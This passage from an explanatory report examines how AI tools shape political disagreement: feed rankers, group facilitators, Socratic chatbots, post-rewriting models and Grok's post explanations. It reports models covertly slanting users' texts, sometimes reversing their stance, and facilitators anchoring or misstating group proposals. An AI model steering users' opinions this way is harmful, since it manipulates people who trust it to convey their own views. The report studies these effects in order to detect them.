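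In all, 1,256 people completed the ten-day experiment. The researchers left their feeds unchanged for three days, then altered them for seven. In one part of the experiment, a random half of participants had hostile posts moved far down their feeds, which cut the number they saw by 91%. Afterwards, they rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than people with normal feeds. In the other part, people who saw extra hostile posts became 2.5 degrees colder. These results are good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about the other side.

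People whose feeds contained fewer hostile posts also rated themselves about 5 points less angry, out of 100, when asked while scrolling. The effect on emotions was gone by the survey after the experiment. Piccardi and colleagues last asked about warmth the day after the feeds went back to normal, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect on warmth lasts.

Piccardi's 2.1 degrees measures how much people warmed towards the other party. Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 degrees as similar, but it measures how much the gap narrowed between people's warmth towards the two parties, and it narrowed partly because people cooled towards their own. Both effects are much smaller than the increase in warmth among Democrats who spent five minutes with a friendly Republican chatbot. That increase soon faded, though, whereas a platform can keep a new ranking in place indefinitely.

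### What ranking could do for Ruth and Carl

These experiments measured feelings about whole parties over days or months, and none followed a quarrel between two people. Diverse Approval, Challenging Stereotypes and Add News didn't change comment threads, where Ruth and Carl are arguing. Only the two Perspective rankers reordered comments.

Ranking would help them most before the first insult. If another hunter had explained the problem with the records, a ranker could have put that comment above Carl's remark about gun safes. Ruth might then have asked Carl about the records instead of calling him paranoid. But a ranker can only choose from what people have written, so it would have nothing useful to show Ruth if no one had mentioned the records.

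Moving Carl's comment down the page helps much less once he has replied to Ruth directly, because she will probably get a notification and read it anyway. Fewer bystanders would see it, though, which might keep them from joining in and making things worse.

A note in the style of Community Notes could help even in the middle of the argument. It might appear under the news story, say that the bill covers private sales and lets the state keep the records, and quote the clause. Both sides could rate this as helpful without conceding anything, and it would give Ruth a clue to what worries Carl. A note predicting that the records will, or won't, become a register of gun owners would probably split the raters, like the first note in the example.

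### Whether bridging rewards bland posts

A common objection to bridging is that it favours bland or centrist content. The easiest way to avoid annoying either side is to say little, and one side may at first dislike a post it badly needs to hear. Shared statements carry a similar risk.

Some of the rankers seem open to this criticism. Diverse Approval would reject a post that Democrats found fascinating and Republicans found dull. Challenging Stereotypes filtered out posts that were strongly partisan, pessimistic, or likely to provoke outrage. Some of the unpublished Community Notes that divided people by their trust in institutions may have been accurate and important. Bertani and colleagues cite evidence that the most polarizing posts are less likely to get a note that both sides accept, although those posts may need one most.

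Supporters of bridging reply that its purpose isn't to make people agree. The definition quoted earlier includes "creating space for productive conflict", and Stray and colleagues write that they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it or enforce consensus. People can also find a note helpful even when it contradicts their own side.

This reply is most convincing for the Perspective rankers, which score how people argue instead of what they want. Carl could oppose the bill completely and still score well if he gave his reasons, described his own experience and acknowledged Ruth's fear. A vague comment that everyone should calm down would earn little for reasoning or personal experience. But the deductions for moral outrage fall most heavily on people who have something to be outraged about. Ruth's story about the lockdown drill would explain to Carl better than any other comment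 why she supports the bill, yet in the example the deductions push it below a polite question. Showing Ruth the low score before she posts could reduce this problem, because she could then remove the insult and keep the story.

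## When a facilitator changes what a group decides: the charity experiment

A ranker influences an argument by choosing what people read, while a facilitator speaks in the conversation, so its remarks can affect what people decide. Google DeepMind's *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* tested this with 879 people and a real donation of $7,200. AI facilitators didn't significantly help groups agree, though participants preferred having them. But groups with a facilitator gave noticeably less to one charity than groups without a facilitator.

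### How the groups divided the money

In November 2025, the researchers put people into anonymous groups of three. Each group considered nine charities, three at a time, over three rounds:

1. Each person privately divided a budget among three charities.
2. The group chatted by text for five minutes.
3. Each person privately divided the budget again.

The researchers split the donation according to the second set of answers. Groups that agreed more had more influence over the split, so participants had a reason to agree.

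Study 1, with 204 people, compared three models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. All had the same short instruction to help the group agree on an exact split. Study 2, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared three conditions:

- A summarizing facilitator restated people's views and pointed out what they shared. Its instructions ruled out suggesting a split or adding ideas.
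- A principles-guided facilitator was supposed to speak only when it noticed one of six problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons.
- Some discussions had no facilitator.

In both studies, every group went through all three conditions in random order.

### Scoring agreement

The researchers scored each group's agreement from 0 to 100, using a standard measure called Krippendorff's alpha. With three people and three charities, their score simplifies to

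agreement score = 100 × (1 − disagreement / total variation)

The disagreement is the sum, across all people and charities, of the squared difference between each person's allocation to a charity and the group's average for that charity. The total variation is the same sum, but with one-third of the budget in place of the group's average.

Suppose that Ruth, Carl and Nadia start with these percentages:

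| | Women's charity | Ocean charity | Rainforest charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Carl | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Nadia | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Average | 46.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |

The disagreement is 800 and the total variation is 1,600, so they score 50, about the average starting score in Study 2. If all three settle on 50/25/25 after talking, they score 100. They would also score 100 if they all settled on 40/30/30, which gives the women's charity a fifth less, because the score measures only how closely people agree.

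This measure also works badly when people want to share the money almost equally. If each person gives 34% to a different charity and 33% to each of the other two, they score 0. The researchers also tried other measures of agreement and again found only small differences between the conditions.

### What the facilitators changed

| Study 2 | No facilitator | Summarizing | Principles-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
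| Agreement score before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Agreement score after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Messages from the three people | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in messages (variance within a group) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Felt heard and understood, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfied with the outcome, out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

Neither facilitator raised agreement significantly more than discussion alone. Agreement rose less with the principles-guided facilitator than with none, although the paper describes the effects of facilitation as consistently positive. Facilitators had little room to increase agreement, since at least half of the discussions without one ended in complete or nearly complete agreement.

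At the end, participants said which round they had preferred, and they chose the facilitated rounds more often than chance would explain. The most common reason was inclusion, which came up 196 times across both facilitators. One participant wrote that the facilitator "made sure everyone was heard". People who preferred the summarizer more often mentioned the structure it provided, while those who preferred the principles-guided version more often mentioned its questions.

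The researchers call this an "illusion of inclusion", because participation was no more equal with a facilitator. The number of messages varied about as much between members as it did without one. The principles-guided facilitator logged 251 decisions to invite quiet members to speak, though it didn't always send a message afterwards.

Both halves of that conclusion should be read with some caution. People didn't report feeling more heard when the researchers asked them right after each round. Inclusion came up only later, when they explained a choice and may have looked for a reason that sounded fair. The paper also reports that people trusted the process more with facilitators, but its published questionnaire has no question about trust. Message counts are also a rough measure of influence, because a quiet member can win over the group with one suggestion.

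Study 1 gives another reason not to rely on participants' preferences. In an average five-minute chat, GPT-5 mini wrote 579 words, while the three people together wrote about 100. Gemini wrote 539 words, and its groups wrote 116. Participants still preferred these two models to Claude, which wrote 226 words and left people slightly more room to talk.

### Which charities gained and lost

The clearest shift was in donations to the Global Fund for Women. Its share of the budget was 5.5 percentage points lower with the principles-guided facilitator than with no facilitator, and 3.8 points lower with the summarizing one (*p* < .001). The International Fund for Animal Welfare got a larger share in Gemini's Study 1 groups than in groups without a facilitator. This is much weaker evidence because every discussion in Study 1 had a facilitator, so the comparison groups came from outside that study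 and the comparison isn't randomized.

The researchers hadn't planned the study around this exploratory analysis. Nine charities and two facilitators allow 18 comparisons, and some would probably look striking by chance. A *p* below .001 would still be significant after correcting for 18 tests. However, each group discussed the women's charity only once, so there were only about 75 groups per condition. If the test counted the members of each group separately, it overstated the evidence, because three people who have just agreed on a split give nearly the same answer.

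The researchers also compared only the final allocations. Comparing how the allocations changed would have helped rule out the possibility that the groups with facilitators happened to like the women's charity less from the start.

If every discussion in Study 2 had counted equally, the two shifts together would have cost the women's charity only about $65 of the $6,281 that the study distributed. Such shifts would be more worrying if a city used a facilitator like this to discuss its budget.

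The transcripts suggest how a facilitator could influence the way a group divides money without arguing for any charity. In one discussion led by Gemini, one person wanted 40% for each of two animal charities and 20% for orphans. Another had chosen 50% for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans, but added "I can definitely change". Gemini repeated this more extreme split and asked whether everyone would be comfortable with it, and all three agreed. It also asked whether anyone wanted to leave a small amount for the orphans. People may treat a number the facilitator repeats as the group's proposal and adjust from there, an effect known as anchoring. But all three people preferred the animal charities, so they might have reached the same split without a facilitator.

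GPT-5 mini influenced another discussion more obviously. It opened by proposing three splits, including one labelled "urgent need", which the first person to answer chose. Later, a participant typed "40-40-20" and explained that the 20 was for the rainforest charity, but GPT-5 mini entered 40 for that charity in its running average. This is a simple example of an unfair restatement. The group ran out of time without agreeing.

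The largest shifts tended to involve charities on which groups without a facilitator had varied most. This fits the researchers' explanation that facilitators gave unusual proposals extra weight by repeating them, since there were more unusual proposals to repeat for those charities. But the explanation doesn't show why the women's charity received less money with either facilitator than without one, since an unusual proposal can be high or low. The charity's supporters may have argued harder for it when nobody was encouraging compromise. The researchers didn't test whether facilitators repeated low proposals for the charity more often than high ones.

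The participants in these discussions were strangers with little at stake. They often agreed from the start, and none of the discussions was a quarrel. People who cared more about the outcome were more likely to want a facilitator, so Ruth and Carl might welcome one. They might also be harder to persuade, because they have firm views about the bill. But on details they hadn't considered, such as how long the state could keep the records, the first figure a facilitator repeated could still influence them a lot.

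### Asking questions before the discussion

A model could also help people prepare and then let them talk without it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,173 Americans in groups of three. The topics were public broadcasting, live facial recognition by police, and a requirement that people work, study or volunteer to keep Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes.

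Before the discussion, participants spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some talked with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. It had instructions not to persuade people or try to make them less extreme. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The groups then talked for ten minutes without any AI.

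| | Chatbot | Writing alone | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opinion change during preparation | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average opinion change from start to finish | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing of the gap between the group's most extreme opinions during discussion | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

All of these figures are points on a 7-point scale. People who used the chatbot changed their opinions earlier, but by the end they had changed them no more than anyone else. Opinions converged most within their groups, but the researchers tested convergence within each condition and didn't report whether the differences between conditions were significant.

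On average, participants turned against facial recognition and the Medicaid requirement whether they had used the chatbot or watched the video. The shared direction matters because equal amounts of change alone don't rule out steering, since chatbot users and video watchers could have moved equally far in opposite directions. Without the video groups, readers might have blamed the chatbot for shifts that also happened without it.

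The quality of discussion also improved (*d* = 0.31 compared with the video), mostly in groups whose members disagreed. Gemma 4 scored the discussions on things like giving reasons, answering counterarguments and seeking common ground, but it was also the model behind the chatbot. When people scored 108 of the messages, their total scores correlated fairly well with Gemma's (0.70), but their scores for respect towards the groups affected by a policy hardly correlated with Gemma's (0.05).

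Right after the preparation, people who had used the chatbot also said they understood their opponents' reasons slightly better than people who had watched the video did (*d* = 0.16). After the discussion, that difference was no longer significant. Participants rated their own understanding, and no opponent checked those ratings.

### Questions that moderate extreme views

Other researchers want to use AI questioning to moderate people's opinions. In *Beyond argumentation*, released in 2025, the Stanford researcher Enríquez reports two experiments with 5,000 participants. The first was about gun laws and mental illness. Some people had a Socratic dialogue, in which a model asked open questions about their reasoning. Others wrote down their reasons, talked with a model about their emotions, or had a model correct their grammar. The Socratic dialogue moderated extreme positions significantly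 more than the other activities did.

The second experiment covered abortion, handguns and voter identification, and compared Socratic dialogue with grammar correction. People with extreme views again became more moderate. They also gave more to causes associated with the other party and endorsed fewer extreme comments. One month later, only some of these effects remained.

The registered plan for this research, *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025), lists moderation as a main outcome, meaning how far people moved from an extreme stance towards a middle-ground position. The other main outcome was how thoughtful their arguments were. The registry gives a start date of 6 February 2025 and a registration date of 26 February, so the researchers may have filed the plan after the first experiment began.

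The dialogue seems to have worked by getting people to consider other perspectives, since the quality of their arguments didn't explain why their views became more moderate. That is encouraging if we want Ruth to think about Carl's reasons. But the effects were strongest among people who had little confidence in their views, had limited contact with the other party and were easily swayed by political leaders. These people may never have examined their opinions until the questions gave them a chance to, or they may have been easy to influence and followed the chatbot instead of a politician.

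Participants felt as much in control of their opinions as people who had only had their grammar corrected. But people can feel in control even when a series of questions has influenced their opinions without their noticing.

### Is moderation a neutral goal?

One argument for aiming at moderation is that polarization harms people who never chose to take part. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, points to the harm it does to democratic institutions and economic stability. On this view, reducing extremism is like reducing pollution. Designers also don't have to favour either party, because they can put the same questions to extreme supporters and extreme opponents. In the first of Walter's two experiments, chatbots reduced polarization by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month.

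Asking questions may also help protect people's autonomy. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) warns that AI could erode it through "nudging", which means arranging choices so that people pick the option someone else considers best. It recommends Socratic dialogue instead, because people can then work towards their own conclusions. Any shift towards more moderate views would then come from their own thinking.

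The objection is that the middle of a scale is itself a political position. A halfway answer on whether people with mental illnesses should be able to buy guns supports a particular policy, such as allowing some of them to do so under certain conditions. Where the middle is also depends on how the question is worded. Ruth would look moderate in a survey about banning all guns and fairly extreme in one about her bill. And the moderate view can be wrong. In the early 19th century, most white Americans considered it extreme to demand an immediate end to slavery.

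A chatbot that treats both sides alike can also help one of them. Suppose six people rate a bill at +5, the strongest support, and four rate it at −2, for an average of +2.2. If the chatbot moves everyone with an extreme view two points towards the middle, the six supporters drop to +3, the four mild opponents stay at −2, and average support for the bill falls to +1.

Questions can contain arguments too. In one of Li and colleagues' conversations, a participant supported the Medicaid requirement because people who receive help should contribute to society. The chatbot asked how that fitted with the fact that people may need to be healthy to work. The question was fair, but it was also one of the best arguments against the requirement, and the participant later moved from mild support to neutral. A chatbot that asked such questions only of supporters could steer a debate without stating an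 opinion.

The objection has less force against guided reflection in general, because a chatbot can guide reflection without aiming to make people less extreme. Li and colleagues instructed their chatbot not to do so, and its users ended up no less extreme than people who had watched the video, but they had better discussions. One participant strongly opposed facial recognition throughout, but after using the chatbot told the group that it could help police catch criminals and find missing people. The two research projects used different topics and measures, so they don't show that the instruction alone made the difference.

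In Communications of the ACM, Sætra criticizes the Habermas Machine partly because newer theories of deliberation emphasize pluralism and conflict more than consensus. This criticism also applies to tools that reward moderation.

A designer can defend moderation as a goal, but shouldn't call it neutral. Someone who only wants help understanding an opponent hasn't agreed to become less extreme, unlike someone who signs up for a tool that promises this. The distinction matters beyond the laboratory because Enríquez, Pentland and colleagues offer Socratic dialogue as one of several tools on deliberation.io, a platform that Washington, D.C., adopted in 2025 for public consultation.

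### How to test for steering

Participants in the charity experiment liked the facilitators, and most users of Li and colleagues' chatbot considered it neutral. These opinions can't show whether people were steered, because nobody saw what they would have decided without help. To detect steering, researchers have to randomly assign some groups to work without help and compare their decisions with those of the assisted groups. The same method can detect slant in text that a model has edited.

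The comparison should cover the direction of any change as well as its size. Even then, a facilitator could change groups' decisions without changing the average. For example, if it makes every group settle on whichever number someone mentions first, some groups will go too high and others too low. Researchers could detect this by assigning different facilitators to repeat different proposals and checking whether each group's decision moves toward the proposal it heard repeated.

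A facilitated group's decision may differ from an unassisted group's for a good reason. Without a facilitator, the loudest person may get their way, and a good facilitator would change that. The comparison shows that the tool influenced the decision, but people have to judge whether the influence was legitimate.

Such a test would need many pairs of people. Suppose half of all unassisted pairs like Ruth and Carl would agree to a bill without the records, and a facilitator raises this to 60%. Researchers would need almost 400 pairs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

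## Political slant in rewritten and explained posts

A language model that only tidies up a post can still change the opinion in it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models rework human-written texts on 13 disputed topics. Although told to keep the writer's meaning, the models tended to shift texts towards one side, for example in favour of gun control and feminism and against atheism. If Ruth and Carl both used such a tool, it could strengthen her case and weaken his.

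The gun-policy chats found no extra change in people's policy views, but they didn't measure whether the reworded messages leaned one way.

### Measuring a shift in opinion

The texts came from two older collections in which each text is labeled as for or against its topic. One contains Twitter posts on six topics, including feminism, atheism and Donald Trump. The other contains single sentences from the web on eight topics, including gun control and the death penalty. Abortion is a topic in both. The models rewrote the posts to improve them and turned the sentences into new posts. Their standing instruction was to be clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". The requests varied, and one was for a more engaging post, which may have encouraged bigger changes.

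The researchers scored the opinion in each text using programs that, like the one in the Habermas Machine study, turn a text's meaning into a list of numbers. For each topic, they averaged the lists for all the texts in favour and, separately, the lists for all the texts against. A new text scores between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), depending on which average its list is closer to. The final score combines the results of five such programs, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

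For each rewritten text,

directional bias = score of the rewritten post − score of the original

The researchers averaged this over equal numbers of posts for and against each topic. Using both sides separates a slant from other kinds of distortion, as these invented scores for posts about Ruth's bill show:

| What the model does | Ruth's post | Carl's post | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the bill | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.20 → 0.25 | +0.05 |
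| Makes both posts milder | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.20 → 0.25 | 0 |
| Makes both posts more extreme | 0.80 → 0.85 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0 |

Other studies have found the distortions in the last two rows. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, AI help made writers' opinions seem about 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale. By contrast, when 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness for *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), the share of neutral essays was 69% higher among those who had a model write much of the text than among those without one. But the heavy users chose to rely on the model, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

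### Which side the rewritten posts favoured

Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, shifted the Twitter posts in favour of every topic except atheism. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, though the bias wasn't statistically clear for a few combinations of model and topic.

The main analysis left out rewritten posts that changed sides completely, because a user would be unlikely to publish them. The table shows how often rewrites by Gemma and by GPT-5.6 Luna changed sides this way. Luna is the only one of the nine models whose weights aren't public.

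| Topic | Model | Against became in favour | In favour became against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | Gemma 3 12B | 31.6% | 0.2% |
| Gun control | GPT-5.6 Luna | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Feminism | Gemma 3 12B | 60.8% | 0.4% |
| Feminism | GPT-5.6 Luna | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | Gemma 3 12B | 1.3% | 19.3% |
| Atheism | GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.6% | 1.5% |

The OpenAI model changed the stance of posts less often on feminism, and on atheism its changes went slightly the other way. On gun control, both models changed posts from opposing it to supporting it far more often than the reverse.

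Some of these changes are obvious. When Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a post that called abortion murder, it ended its version with the hashtag "#ProChoice". Another model rewrote a sarcastic post about melting ice, tagged "#climatechangehoax", as a sincere warning tagged "#ClimateAction". The model seems not to have detected the sarcasm, which would be a serious weakness in a heated argument.

The researchers also tested whether models push texts towards their own stated opinions. They had each model complete a statement that began "I believe that" and scored the completions in the same way as the texts. The correlation between these opinions and the directional bias was moderate (*r* = .41), so the opinions account for about 17% of the variation in the bias. For example, the models expressed positive opinions of atheism but tended to shift people's posts against it. Asking a model for its opinion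 is therefore a poor test of how it will edit other people's posts. Some of the correlation could also come from scoring errors, since both measures used the same scoring method.

### Whether the score measures opinion

The scores matched the labels for 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the sentences. They were least accurate on feminism (82%) and gun control (83%), two of the clearest examples of bias. Differences in tone could push the results in one direction, though random errors wouldn't. If posts against feminism tend to be ruder than posts for it, a model that removes the rudeness could raise the score without changing the opinion.

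Two of the paper's examples show this problem. In one, a writer tells Hillary Clinton to stop sending emails, but adds "I love you" and promises to vote for her. The rewritten post makes the same points more cheerfully, but its score rose from 0.72 to 0.98. In the other, someone worries about ending up as a vicar because people keep asking about it. This text is counted as being against atheism, although it contains no opinion on the subject.

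Tsirtsis and colleagues ran several checks:

- They scored abortion texts from each collection using the averages from the other. Accuracy stayed at 83% to 84%, so the scores don't depend heavily on the format of the text.
- They put the posts that had changed sides back into the analysis, and the results were similar.
- They told Gemma that it held conservative or liberal views, in varying strengths. The bias moved as expected. On abortion, for example, the bias in favour weakened and then reversed as the instructions became more conservative.

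These checks show that the score picks up real political differences, but not that a perfectly fair rewrite would have a bias of zero. To test that, the researchers could have had human editors improve the same posts, or asked people on both sides to compare each rewritten post with its original. They acknowledge that a study with human participants would help.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared models with people, using 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The students had revised their essays after feedback from an expert, and three models revised the same drafts with the same feedback. The students' changes in meaning were small and went in many directions, while the models' were larger and shifted the essays towards support for self-driving cars. The models often changed the meaning even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that the perks "do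 not outweigh the persistent cons", and Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the argument, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

### How a small slant could grow between two people

A single edit usually moves an opinion only slightly. To study what happens when people keep reading and answering edited messages, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard mathematical model of how opinions spread. In each round, everyone updates their opinion:

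new opinion = λ × first opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion heard from others

Here λ is stubbornness, the weight people give their first opinion. With AI editing, people hear an altered version, *f*(*x*), of each other's real opinion *x*.

Suppose that Carl starts at 0.2 on the bill and Ruth at 0.8, that both have a λ of 0.2, and that the AI applies

*f*(*x*) = 0.9*x* + 0.07

This is the same as 0.9*x* + 0.1 × 0.7, so every message becomes 90% the writer's opinion and 10% a fixed opinion of 0.7. One edit moves an opinion of 0.5 to 0.52. The researchers compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who never changes their mind.

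In the first round, Ruth's 0.8 reaches Carl as 0.79, and his 0.2 reaches her as 0.25:

- Carl: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.672
- Ruth: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.360

They have swapped sides, because each gives so much weight to what the other wrote. The swings shrink in later rounds.

| | Carl | Ruth | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.600 |
| After one round | 0.672 | 0.360 | 0.516 | 0.312 |
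| After two rounds | 0.355 | 0.700 | 0.528 | 0.345 |
| Long run with AI editing | 0.522 | 0.592 | 0.557 | 0.070 |
| Long run without it | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.500 | 0.067 |

The average stops moving when it equals 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9 × average + 0.07). Solving for the average gives 0.156 / 0.28, or about 0.557. The total shift of 0.057 is nearly three times the effect of one edit, because each round starts from opinions that earlier edits have already moved.

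Carl ends up slightly in favour of the bill with AI editing and slightly against it without the editing. The gap between him and Ruth is almost the same either way, so a researcher who measured only that gap would see almost no sign of the AI's influence.

Stubborn people are much less affected. When everyone has the same λ and influence is equal in both directions, the shift in the average is the effect of one edit multiplied by

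(1 − λ) / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − λ))

where 0.9 is the share of the writer's opinion that survives editing. With a λ of 0.8, the multiplier is only 0.24, so the pair's average would move by about 0.005. The slant grows only if λ is below about 0.47, and people in a real quarrel may well be more stubborn than that.

The researchers also simulated opinions on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 accounts, assigning the accounts starting opinions and having 60% of them use Gemma's edits. The long-run shift on abortion was up to 8.9 times the average effect of one round of editing, though a ratio like this can be high partly because the one-round effect is very small.

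All of this comes from a model rather than observations of people. The model assumes that readers take edited posts at face value and keep giving each other the same weight, which Ruth and Carl might not do after exchanging insults. An experiment with 7,996 readers gives some support to the idea that distorted text has more influence. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs the same writers wrote alone. The difference was 2.9 points where AI had changed readers' impressions most, and unclear where it had changed them least. Readers saw each argument only once, so the experiment doesn't show whether such effects build up.

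### How Grok explained posts about abortion

Models also explain posts that people have already published. On X, the "Explain this post" feature uses Grok to add three short points of context. If Carl used it on one of Ruth's posts, his impression of what she meant would depend partly on Grok's explanation.

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the feature's published instructions on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. They ran each post through Grok five times, which gave 1,170 points of context, and had GPT-5.4 label each point as for abortion, against it or neutral. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the points supported the post's side and 10% opposed it, while for pro-life posts most were supportive and 4% opposed. The researchers estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38.

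That difference could partly reflect the posts themselves, for example if more of the pro-life ones made claims that Grok could find evidence for. The next test avoids this problem because it used the same posts throughout. X's instructions contain four guidelines on what makes a good answer, and the researchers left out one at a time. Only one significantly increased the bias, the guideline asking for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", where "based" is internet slang for being unafraid to say unpopular things. Including it widened the gap in support by 20 points, and Grok showed no statistically significant bias without it. The guideline also includes an instruction to remain objective and doesn't mention abortion, so X may not have expected this effect.

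The posts were about ten years old and covered one topic, and the researchers used Grok's developer interface, not the feature itself. They also defined taking sides broadly. One example they gave GPT-5.4 as "for" abortion was a research finding about when a fetus can feel pain, so an accurate fact could count as support. The audit therefore shows which side Grok's explanations helped, not whether they were false. It also doesn't show whether they correctly described what the writer meant, which is what Carl would need to know.

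### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

Slanted help can also change what the writer believes. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a GPT-3 assistant set up to favour one answer. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's view, and so did their answers in a survey afterwards. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased.

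In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some saw AI suggestions in favour of testing as they typed. On a 5-point scale, their opinions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote without help. Reading a list of the same arguments before writing had a smaller effect, so the information alone doesn't explain the shift.

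About 30% of the people shown suggestions accepted none of them, and their opinions shifted too. They weren't a random group, but the result suggests that ignoring the suggestions gives little protection against being influenced by them.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received slanted suggestions moved towards the AI's position, while the opinions of those who wrote without help didn't change. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, someone typed "In my view" and the AI suggested continuing that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. About three-quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions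 "reasonable and balanced".

Interviews in *Reactive Writers* suggest one way this happens. The researchers showed 19 people replays of their writing sessions. AI suggestions had appeared whenever people paused for a couple of seconds, often before they had worked out what to say, so they started judging the AI's ideas instead of coming up with their own. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted several criticisms the AI suggested because "they weren't wrong". People still felt in control because they could delete any suggestion. In records from the 2023 experiment, the topics of the suggestions also predicted what people wrote about, even after the researchers accounted for text copied from the AI.

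In all these experiments, the researchers slanted the assistant on purpose and measured only short-term effects. None of the experiments tested the unintended slant that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured, which may be too weak to change a writer's mind.

### Possible safeguards

The simplest safeguard is to tell the model not to change the opinion, but the nine models already had a short instruction to keep the writer's meaning. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* tested a longer, 113-word instruction explaining that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme and that most writers dislike this. The exaggeration was 6.2 points with the longer instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = .08).

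Choosing between drafts worked better, cutting the exaggeration to 3.4 points. The AI wrote several versions of each paragraph. One model, trained on readers' ratings, predicted how each version would come across, and a second used the writer's notes to predict how the writer's own paragraph would come across. The system then picked the version that seemed closest. However, the two models' predictions were off by an average of about 6 and 9 points, so the method can reduce distortion overall but can't guarantee that any particular post is accurate. Writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 49% of the time, compared with 59% without the safeguard, probably because the new versions also seemed less confident and less clear. The same method could in principle target a slant towards one side, but the researchers tested it only on exaggeration.

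Warnings have worked poorly when people write with AI. In the 2026 experiments, neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards reduced the change in people's opinions. Another test, with 669 writers, used pop-up notices, some of which said that AI makes opinions seem more extreme. The notices didn't reliably change how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

Warnings have worked better in other settings. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue with 2,144 Americans about economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. Warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive and led them to argue back more. People may be more alert when an AI openly disagrees with them than when it helps them finish a sentence. But such distrust can also make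 people reject accurate corrections. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, warnings helped people avoid copying an AI's mistakes in a classification task, although in one of three experiments they still followed its wrong suggestions while it was assisting them.

Letting people check the text is a weak safeguard on its own. When writers had to edit an AI paragraph until it reflected their opinion, they changed it only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63% of the time, even though most of them objected to AI making their views seem more extreme. They might have read more carefully if they had been sending it to someone they knew.

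Writing a full draft first seems to reduce the distortion. The same researchers randomly varied what the AI received. Across 20 qualities that readers rated, the average distortion was 10.5 points when the AI received only a number showing how much the writer agreed, and 4.8 points when it rewrote a full paragraph. Abdulhai and colleagues found that people who used a model mainly for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without one, though they had chosen to use it lightly. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help.

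Developers could also train models to make careful edits. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to inappropriate arguments and scores the edits on how close they stay to the original meaning and how human they seem. That is close to what Ruth and Carl need, but it is hard to do well. In one of the worst edits, a model replaced "This is no different" with a claim that the government makes women undergo screening before they run for office.

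The Grok audit shows that platforms can test their own tools for political slant. They can run equal numbers of posts from each side through a feature, compare the results, and remove instructions one at a time to find the cause of any slant. Outsiders could do this for Grok only because X had published its instructions.

### What EU law requires

The European Union may not require such tests. Tsirtsis and colleagues conclude that slanting a user's text is "problematic" but legal under the two main laws that might apply, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

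| Rule | What it requires | Why it may not cover slanted edits |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers must document how they test their models and what the models can and can't do | It is unclear whether they have to test for slant |
| AI Act, the largest models | Developers must assess and reduce "systemic risks" | Slanted wording is unlikely to count as one |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Strict checks on AI intended to influence elections or voting | Writing and explaining tools don't have that purpose |
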